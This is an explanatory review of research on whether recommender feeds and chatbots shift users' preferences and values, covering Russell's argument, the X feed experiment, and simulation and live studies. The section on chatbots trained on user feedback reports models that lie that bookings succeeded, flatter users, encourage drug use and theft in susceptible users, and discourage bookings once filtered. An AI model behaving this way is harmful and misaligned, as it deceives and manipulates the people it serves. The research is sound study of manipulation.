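# How AI Systems Change Human Preferences and Values

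## Do recommender systems change what their users want?

AI systems that recommend content or talk with people can change what those people want and value. Advertisers, teachers and friends have always done this too, but a social media feed is adjusted by software to each person's responses, many times a day, for a company that usually earns more when people respond more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularized this concern in *Human Compatible* (2019), claiming that social media algorithms raise their scores by changing what their users want. Other researchers have since disputed this claim, and some have run experiments on real users.

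In this debate, a preference is what a person would choose or rate higher at a given moment. It can pass within hours, as when a hungry person picks a cooking video over the news. A value is a general and usually lasting standard of what matters, which a person uses to judge many choices. Someone who prizes honesty, for example, expects it from family, tradespeople and politicians. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes a case where a preference for medical news changes but the value behind it, concern for a friend, does not. Your friend is having tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it. The results are reassuring and your interest ends, but the feed may keep showing you posts about the illness.

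Values also change, usually more slowly than preferences. The EA Forum's *Value drift*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines value drift as any change in the values of a person or community, and says it can be desirable because people may become wiser. A law student who enrolled for the money and graduates wanting to defend tenants has undergone value drift, and may be glad of it. An induced preference shift is narrower, covering only the change that a system causes, compared with what would have happened without it. A man who moves next to a park and takes up running would probably have come to like running videos anyway, so his feed may be full of them without having caused much of the change in his preferences.

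A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually to increase clicks or viewing time. AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) similarly describes the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and YouTube as rules that predict what each user will engage with. The predictions are based on users' past behaviour, which Trattner points out reveals little about their reasons. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether it is true. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, though it combines those instructions with the signals it already used. In August 2026 Myers reported on a Stanford study designed to measure the gap between what people value and what the algorithms amplify.

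Engineers can train recommender systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, often over many steps. For example, a music app might receive a point whenever a listener finishes a song. Over millions of songs, training shifts the app's choices towards those that earn points.

Russell's argument depends on how far ahead the system's score reaches. A myopic system is trained to choose the item with the highest expected reward from the user's next response, r₁. A long-horizon system is trained to choose items in the way that gives the highest expected total reward over T steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. An item that changes the user changes the later terms of that sum, so its effect on the user counts towards the long-horizon score but not the myopic one. In a restaurant, for example, a waiter on commission for one night pushes the most expensive bottle, but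 an owner who counts on the same guest for ten years might do better to teach the guest to like wine, even at a loss on the first glass.

### Russell's argument

The core of the argument is a paragraph in Russell's *Human Compatible*, which *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes at length. Companies typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell argues that algorithms achieve this by changing users, rather than simply showing them what they like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The better a system can predict a user, the better it can choose items the user is likely to click on, which brings in revenue. Russell says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable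 in their clicking. He reasons that the user's mind is part of the algorithm's environment, so an algorithm that learns to modify its environment for reward will learn to modify the user's mind. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Suppose an app can show a user either gardening videos, which she clicks 50% of the time, or angry political videos, which she clicks 40% of the time at first. Suppose also that seeing the first political video makes her more interested in the rest, so she clicks 70% of them. On average, ten gardening videos get 5 clicks, and ten political videos get 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. Myopic training favors gardening videos because it maximizes only the chance of the next click. Long-horizon training favors political videos because, despite the lower click rate on the first one, the change in her interests leads to more clicks overall.

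Russell described this long-term optimisation in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022). He said the algorithm represents each person only as a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions. Training produces a policy, a rule that uses this history to pick the next item, and adjusts it to maximise the long-term rate of clicking. He compared this to a trip to San Francisco, where getting out of the chair achieves nothing in itself but is a necessary step in the plan. No single item needs to have much effect, because hundreds of nudges a day add up. Russell considered the polarisation a by-product that the companies had not intended.

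In the same World Economic Forum interview, he was more cautious about the evidence than in his book. He called the available data suggestive but "not conclusive", because the companies don't share their records of trillions of events a week. He based the claim on mathematical models that he and his colleagues had built. A Berkeley team that included Russell and the researcher Micah Carroll simulated such systems, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

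A later version of Russell's argument comes from an interview with the Foresight Institute, online by October 2024. According to getAbstract's summary of the interview, *Human Compatible AI*, Russell now frames the argument in terms of reinforcement learning: the policy reshapes its environment, here the user's brain, to earn more reward. The summary also credits him with a general mathematical result, that hard optimisation of an incomplete objective drives whatever the objective omits to extreme values. This result applies to a real feed only if training can detect how today's items change next month's clicks, which his critics doubt.

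### A simpler explanation

Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but the claim that it was already happening surprised him. He reasoned that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any accuracy an algorithm gained that way would be too small to stand out from the noise and from the larger gains of showing people what they would click on today.

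He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. An algorithm that introduces a viewer to a YouTube channel may gain clicks on the channel's next ten videos without changing what the viewer wants. In *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein told Mineo (2026) that he is grateful when an algorithm tells him about a new book on constitutional law, a subject that already interested him.

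Freitas-Groff asked his question on the EA Forum as zdgroff (2021), and a commenter called reallyeli offered a rival explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. Watching it may well make them more extreme, so that they click on still more of it, but the algorithm gains nothing by changing them. Freitas-Groff replied that he also favoured this explanation and did not understand why Russell rejected it.

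Others in the thread disagreed. Ozzie Gooen thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked whether a dispute about abortion would count as a matter of preferences or of information. He argued that news organisations seem to change what people want without any help from algorithms, so software that steers people towards those organisations will too. This is a fair reason to expect recommender systems to change what users want, but it doesn't support Russell's account of the cause. Sam Clarke objected that talk of what an algorithm "intends" was irrelevant, because Russell claimed only that changing users is a good way to score well in training.

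In reply, reallyeli proposed a test that avoids the word, which was to ask whether training would still select the same model if extreme content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately. An earlier suggestion in the thread was to offer an algorithm two items, one that users are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that polarises those who do. The gardening example has this form. If the user instead clicked the angry clips six times in ten from the start, myopic training would choose them too, and she would change just the same. The two explanations predict different feeds only when the angry clips get fewer clicks than the alternative at first, so a feed full of extreme posts, with users who have grown more extreme, is consistent with either explanation.

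### Incentives and side effects

A training objective creates an influence incentive when the highest-scoring behaviour includes changing the user. Side-effect influence is change that a system causes in its users without an incentive from its training objective. Television, for example, changed how people spent their evenings, although television sets had no objective that rewarded this. A company that shortened its training horizon would remove the influence incentive but could leave the side effects unchanged.

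In the post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann (2023) started from "performative power", a measure that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2022 of how far a firm that runs an algorithmic system can cause change in a population. A weather forecaster has none, because forecasts don't affect the weather, but a famous critic who predicts that a restaurant will be full can fill it. A firm with this power can improve its predictions by steering people towards the behaviour it predicts, and Ammann argued that the pursuit of profit would lead firms to make people easier to predict. As evidence she cited studies of "popularity bias", the tendency of recommendation platforms to narrow the range of what they recommend. She expected personal AI assistants to make their users more predictable too, and imagined one that scores better once its user stops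 trying new dishes and always asks for burger and fries. Ammann judged the legitimacy of a change by the person's ability to steer and correct it, and by that standard such shifts are illegitimate.

In a reply beneath the post, Micah Carroll, lead author of the simulation study with Russell, called it a misconception that recommenders will try to make people predictable. Their objective is to maximize reward, and making users predictable is only one way to do that. A user's values could shift constantly but stay within a range where almost anything the system does earns a high reward. A person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing. This objection weakens the argument in *Human Compatible*, which relies on predictability. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell also spoke of making people more "susceptible" to whatever comes next, and the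 objection does not apply to that wording.

Carroll also argued that most recommenders were myopic, meaning that they chose the single item the user was most likely to engage with at that moment. Clickbait does well by that measure, though it may make a person harder to predict later. He therefore classed popularity bias as a side effect. In his view, incentives to manipulate users arise when engineers train a system on long-term engagement, and good intentions do not remove them. Even a wholly benevolent firm would have to specify which changes in a person's values are acceptable, and would probably get this wrong.

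Ammann agreed that recommenders were myopic in the way Carroll described. She now said that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the economic logic of the firms that use it. Her one remaining reservation, that the answer depends on what one counts as part of the optimiser, is a good one. Suppose a company tries two versions of a myopic feed for six months and keeps the one whose users come back more often. Neither version takes account of anything past the next click, but the company's choice between them still rewards any lasting change in users that brings them back more often. Russell had made a similar point when he said that revenue protects a successful algorithm from alteration, whatever else the algorithm does.

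It is hard to establish how many recommenders now train on long horizons. In the 2021 thread, the commenter Flodorner pointed to a Facebook paper on adjusting notifications by deep reinforcement learning. The method suggested some planning ahead, but it was unclear from the paper whether a myopic method would have done as well. Carroll noted that many recommender systems were already trying multi-step objectives. Both remarks are years old, and neither includes an estimate of how common the practice is. Russell's mechanism is possible, and some companies have built the sort of system that could exhibit it.

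### The experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied how much a feed changes people by running an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from strangers. Because any user could switch feeds, the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85 percent of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

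About three quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic feed before the study and the rest had used the chronological feed, so random assignment produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed with those assigned to stay. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those assigned to switch to the chronological feed with those assigned to stay. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

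| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress (inflation, immigration, crime) | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Takes a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every figure in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the right-hand column is. The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95 percent interval around the 4.7 points runs from 0.7 to 8.7. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. That shift is modest, but the evidence for it is stronger than for any single question. Republicans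 and independents appear to account for the shift, since Democrats hardly moved. The study found no detectable change in which party people identified with or in how warmly they felt towards each side.

The researchers think that switching the algorithm on had an effect, and switching it off did not, because of the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed carried more posts from political activists than the chronological one and less than half as many from news organisations, and it boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People new to it began to follow conservative activists. The researchers had moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithm and left others on it the chronological feed. They compared what both groups would see on a purely chronological feed, and found 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for the group they had moved. Someone who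 turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows all the accounts it led them to, and so still sees much of the same content.

This also helps explain an older result that seemed to show that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but did not detectably change their political attitudes or polarisation. The trial only removed the algorithm, which had no effect on attitudes on X either. The two studies are therefore consistent, though differences between the platforms might also explain the contrast.

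A weakness of this explanation is that follows were not assigned at random. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than typical users. The result held after the sample was reweighted to even out such differences, but reweighting could not adjust for traits the survey didn't measure. A desire for control, for example, might lead a person both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to losing it.

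For political attitudes, the X trial is good evidence of an induced shift. People who switched to the algorithmic feed answered differently from those who stayed on the chronological feed, whose answers show roughly what the others would have said without the algorithm. The trial is much weaker evidence for Russell's mechanism, because Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the people whose opinions moved became more predictable or more profitable as a result. They also had no access to the objective behind either feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which is what one would expect from a system that selects posts likely to get the next click, if activists' posts tend to get it. The researchers note that effects like these depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Engagement rose among those who switched the algorithm on, but livelier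 posts would raise it even if the readers had not changed.

The survey also measured little beyond opinion. A ranking of policy issues is a preference in the sense used here, but it can change without any change in the underlying values. A person who sees more posts about crime may come to think crime is more common and rank it higher, while caring about safety as much as before. Party loyalty, which shifts less easily, did not change in seven weeks. Emily Weinstein, a Harvard researcher who has spent more than 15 years listening to young people talk about technology, gave Mineo an example that involves values in the fuller sense. A 16-year-old girl told Weinstein that her feed was full of posts that seemed to push marriage at 18 and children by 20, as if life were "supposed to be" that way. The girl had noticed the pressure and was arguing against it.

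## Can unwanted preference shifts be predicted and prevented before release?

The experiment on X measured a feed's effects on people who were already using it. A company that wanted to avoid shifting its users' preferences would need to estimate a new algorithm's effects before releasing it. The simulation study by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposed a way to make such estimates and to train recommenders that cause fewer unwanted shifts. The method worked in simulation, but under assumptions that a real platform may not meet.

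### Predicting how preferences will move

The method represents a user's preferences as a vector u, which is a list of numbers, and each item as a vector x. Suppose the first number stands for gardening and the second for politics. A user at (1, 0) likes gardening and has no interest in politics. The method calculates engagement as u·x by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This user's engagement with a gardening video at (1, 0) is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and her engagement with a political video at (0, 1) is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

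A platform can't observe its users' preferences. It can only record the set of items it showed each user, called a slate, and what the user chose. To infer preferences from these choices, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model in which the probability of choosing an item from the slate is proportional to e^(β u·x), where u represents the user's preferences and x represents the item. β sets how consistent the user's choices are. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks the item that suits her best.

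The researchers then train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from her history, and the choice model uses this estimate to predict what she will choose. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit users' actual choices, and the network thereby learns how preferences tend to move after particular slates.

Engineers can then test a recommender that no user has seen. The new recommender picks a slate, the network simulates the user's choice, and both go into the history for the next round. Engineers can run this simulation many times to forecast where users' preferences will end up. The researchers also trained a version that infers a user's starting preferences from her later choices, then simulates how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender from the beginning. This is useful because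 the old recommender may already have changed the preferences of the users in the records.

### Penalising the shifts

Predicting a preference shift does not establish whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and treat distance from these as a warning, instead of defining bad shifts. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. The other is her natural preference shift, ideally how her preferences would change if she could see everything on the platform and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the researchers use the preferences she would develop if the platform recommended items at random, an approximation that later work criticises.

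To measure distance, they take the items a user chose under the new recommender and compare two sums. E is the engagement those items bring under the preferences she now has, and E₀ is what the same items would have brought under her initial preferences. The distance is E − E₀. A large gap means that she now enjoys things she would not have cared for before. Replacing E₀ with Eₙ, the engagement under her natural preferences, gives the distance from the other baseline. The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement. If each has a weight of one third, it simplifies:

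E − ⅓(E − E₀) − ⅓(E − Eₙ) = ⅓(E + E₀ + Eₙ)

Maximising this is the same as maximising the plain sum E + E₀ + Eₙ, which is the combined score that the researchers report.

Suppose the gardener at (1, 0) would naturally stay there. A recommender that leaves her alone and shows her the gardening video earns engagement of 1. One that moves her to (0, 2), a strong interest in politics, and shows her the political video earns 2, so training on engagement alone favours moving her. The combined score favours leaving her alone, which earns 1 under each of the three sets of preferences, for a total of 3. Moving her earns 2 under her new preferences and 0 under both baselines, for a total of 2. However, the penalty discourages moving her without ruling it out. If the recommender could push her to (0, 4), moving her would score 4 and again beat leaving her alone.

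### Results on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle, and engagement depended on how closely the two directions matched. Users drifted towards preferences that they expected their future feeds to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences.

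Users started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made users near 270 degrees choose most consistently, which increases engagement because consistent users pick the items that suit them. A long-horizon recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users to 270 degrees, and it did move them there. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. With random slates, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees.

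The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step histories, training the neural network on 7,500 and checking it on the rest. They first tested the penalty without the network, giving the recommenders full access to how the simulated users worked. The table gives the average scores over 1,000 runs.

| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
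| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would have found worthless under their initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, to below the level of the ordinary myopic recommender. A company that depends on engagement would have little reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily.

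The penalised system was trained to maximise the combined score, so its 16.05 is good evidence only that the training works. Whether the users are better off depends on how good the two baselines are, which the experiment could not test. The researchers also designed these users so that a system could gain by manipulating them, and they acknowledge that this is not true of every real setting.

They then repeated the test with the learned network in place of full access, as a company would have to. On the true simulated users, the long-horizon recommender's combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. Engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48, a smaller drop than before. The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's scores. It predicted a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and a score under natural preferences of 1.48, when the true score was −1.83.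 It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. On this evidence, a company could use the method to choose between two recommenders but should not rely on it to certify one as safe.

### From simulation to a real platform

The method needs a choice model that is roughly right. When Carroll and colleagues used the wrong values of β, the estimates stayed close to the best achievable, though larger errors made them worse. A bad choice model also predicted choices less well, which a company could check against its own records. The harder problem is that different preferences can lead to the same choice. The simulated users also had to choose something from every slate, whereas real people can close the app. The method tracks only momentary preferences, so it could miss a change in someone's values.

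The training data also made natural shifts easier to predict. In half of the histories, the recommender showed an even mix of all content 80 percent of the time, which is close to the random feed that defines natural shifts. The network would have to extrapolate much further for a platform that had never shown its users a similar feed.

Work with real data has addressed parts of the problem. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) modelled changing tastes in a book dataset, including those of a reader whose interest in children's books dropped sharply. Recommendations might have caused such a drop, but so might a child growing up. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites Carroll and colleagues' method as one that learns preference change from data, and describes another such work as mainly concerned with changes that have outside causes.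 *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, explains why it is statistically difficult to separate acquired tastes from existing ones. People who watched thrillers last month and watch them again this month may have acquired the taste from the first batch, or may have had it all along. None of these three papers tests the penalty on a live platform. Outsiders would struggle to run such a test because almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out.

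In a 2024 paper they led together, Carroll and Marcus Williams listed Carroll's 2022 method among several proposed remedies and wrote that it was unclear whether any of them could prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions.

### Chatbots trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.

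Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through, even though its booking tool always failed. When users asked whether to try something risky, the model left out the drawbacks. It agreed with political views, however extreme. As a therapist, it encouraged drug use and theft, and advised a man addicted to methamphetamine to take a small dose to get through the working week.

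Most real people would not reward such a therapist, so the researchers ran a version in which only some users did. These susceptible users had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating everyone else properly. It learned to tell the groups apart even in a run where the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When nothing distinguished the groups at the start, the model had to identify susceptible users from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of its conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

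This is evidence of an influence incentive, but little evidence of induced preference shifts. The susceptible users already wanted approval, and the model learned to supply it. Williams and colleagues called the behaviour "feedback gaming" partly because "tampering" suggested deeper and more lasting changes to preferences or values. The conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly. A short training horizon therefore does not protect against manipulation that is rewarded immediately.

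### How well the countermeasures worked

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). A company that relied on those tests could have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem.

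Filtering worked better. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking people out of making them. When one user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the assistant warned that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the results, Carroll (2024) compared the process to a game of "whack a mole".

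The team explained the failures in an online post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed the subtler manipulation. In the therapy setting, it caught most of the harm, and by the end it was rejecting almost every conversation. The model learned from the remaining conversations, in which slightly more indulgent replies earned slightly higher ratings, and extrapolated to extremely indulgent replies. The same filter would have blocked most of the harmful therapy replies if applied to the finished chatbot's output, so in that setting, checking replies before users see them looks more promising than cleaning the training data.

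The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that training against manipulation has had mixed success, and warns that rewarding truthful output can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

### Evidence from real users

All the users in these experiments were simulated, so it matters whether real people reward the same things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated. An automated classifier flagged those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently already acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. The researchers also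 tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, and it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged replies that carried these risks. Raw ratings therefore look riskier as a training signal than the scoring model does.

OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the reward it had added, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, probably amplified the problem in combination with other changes. Some expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in a small trial liked the model.

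In a more controlled test, Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would mark its replies with a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained version earned 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, because people often leave a heart when they sign off. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, scores calculated before release had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts afterward. Meta could forecast how people would react to a new model, but hearts don't measure whether the model has changed them. Han and colleagues caution that even long-term signals, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict.

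Developers can also test for influence directly, on volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India, extending tests that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. The experiments measure both the model's manipulative behaviour and changes in what participants believe and do, so they don't require assumptions about how people make choices. They could still miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 2 percent of people are susceptible, a trial with 500 participants will include about ten of them, and serious harm to ten people may barely change the average.

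## When is an AI system's influence on someone's values legitimate?

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed does not depend on how a preference changes. It would count a love of opera as distance from someone's initial preferences whether she spent a year acquiring it or a feed pressed it on her. In a 2023 series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann instead judges a change by how it happens. She argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. She relies on three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how they change.

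The posts are a shortened version of a paper that Ammann had submitted for publication. In 2023, she presented the same argument at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Only the abstract seems to have appeared since.

### Why values are not fixed

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, describes several kinds of value change. Anna gives up meat because she has come to think animals matter morally, so a new value replaces an old one. Bob values courage and comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people in other ways. For any of these to be a real change, the person must have been able to develop differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps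 the peace. If only one outcome had been possible, growing up would merely have revealed a value the child already had.

Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered. They can't already hold values about things they have no concept of, so they have to form new ones. Her examples include modern contraception, which changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women.

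She also draws on two philosophers. L. A. Paul describes "transformative experiences", which change a person deeply, including her values, in ways she can't fully imagine beforehand. Becoming a parent is the usual example, since a woman deciding whether to have a child has only her present values to go by, and motherhood may change them. Agnes Callard describes "aspiration", a slower and more deliberate change, as when someone who can't yet tell what is good about fine cooking sets out to learn to appreciate it. Callard says such a person acts on "proleptic reasons", which rest on a value she so far grasps only in part. If Callard is right, people can change their values rationally and on purpose.

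One objection is that only shallow values change, in the service of deeper ones that stay fixed. If you want a yellow box because you think it contains chocolates, you lose interest when you learn that it is empty, but you like chocolate as much as before. A man who learns to love poetry may likewise have found a new source of pleasure, which he valued all along. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change, so the theory can fit any change. Knowing that the man seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz next. This shows that the theory is unhelpful, though it could still be true.

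A reader of the posts objected on different grounds, conceding that people's ultimate values do drift but arguing that people should work out what those values are and protect them from any change. One response is an argument Ammann borrows from John Stuart Mill, that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so have reason to keep the freedom to change their minds. Someone who settled her ultimate values permanently at 25 would lock in any mistakes they contained.

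### Three people who come to love jazz

For Ammann, legitimacy depends only on the process by which a value changes. She took the word from political philosophy, where an election can be legitimate whoever wins it. She avoids judging the resulting value because the change also alters the standard a person would judge it by. A man who lived for his career and now lives for his children may see the change as an improvement, while his younger self would have thought it a waste, and neither standpoint is neutral.

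In each of her three examples, someone comes to value jazz, so any moral difference between the examples must come from the process. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually loves the music as a friend of his does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system fills their feed with videos about it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on jazz.

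Daniel chose to begin and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology to weaken her control over what followed. Ammann concludes from this contrast that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

Ammann concludes that the change in Finley is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, and the company chose the videos largely for its own profit. Feeds can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and reflect. On Ammann's account, legitimacy can come in degrees, and most changes that feeds cause are probably about as legitimate as Finley's.

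### What chatbots do to people's values

Ammann supported her third premise mainly by analogy with other outside influences, such as friends, institutions and older technologies. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) later tested the premise on chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, one at a time, wrote advice on each and then filled in a questionnaire about values. In one dilemma, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live.

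Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers told each chatbot to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason, without recommending a decision or advocating any value, and they did not name any values in the instructions.

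The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each one resembles them. The researchers averaged the ratings for personal values, such as independence and success, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and care for others. A score of zero means equal weight on both. All four groups started slightly on the social side, between −0.29 and −0.47. The effect of a chatbot is then

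(change in the chat group's score) − (change in the reading group's score).

This came to 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, all towards personal values. These effects equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the first-round scores, similar in size to those of experiments that set out to change people's values. In the third round, when nobody used AI, the differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

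Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power, and participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. Participants thought well of all three chatbots, but their ratings of trust, likeability and quality did not significantly predict whose values shifted. A company that surveyed its users about the chatbot would probably have missed the effect.

The chats took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time to think. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the common direction reflects the Western, individualist leaning that earlier studies found in commercial models. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not score which way the advice leaned, so it isn't known whether the shift changed what anyone recommended. They found an induced preference shift but did not establish a lasting change in values.

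Chats designed to change moral judgments had longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who has performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5. They discussed four other acts with a second chatbot, which kept the conversation off morality. The table gives the average ratings of those who came back after two weeks.

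| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The two persuasive conversations had statistically significant effects at both later points, and the neutral chats had none. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the influence.

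One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to move anyway when people rate the same thing twice. The neutral chats don't rule this out, because they covered high and low ratings together, and the upward and downward movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Even so, a new rating of one act, like the new ranking of policy issues in the X experiment, may not reflect a change in values.

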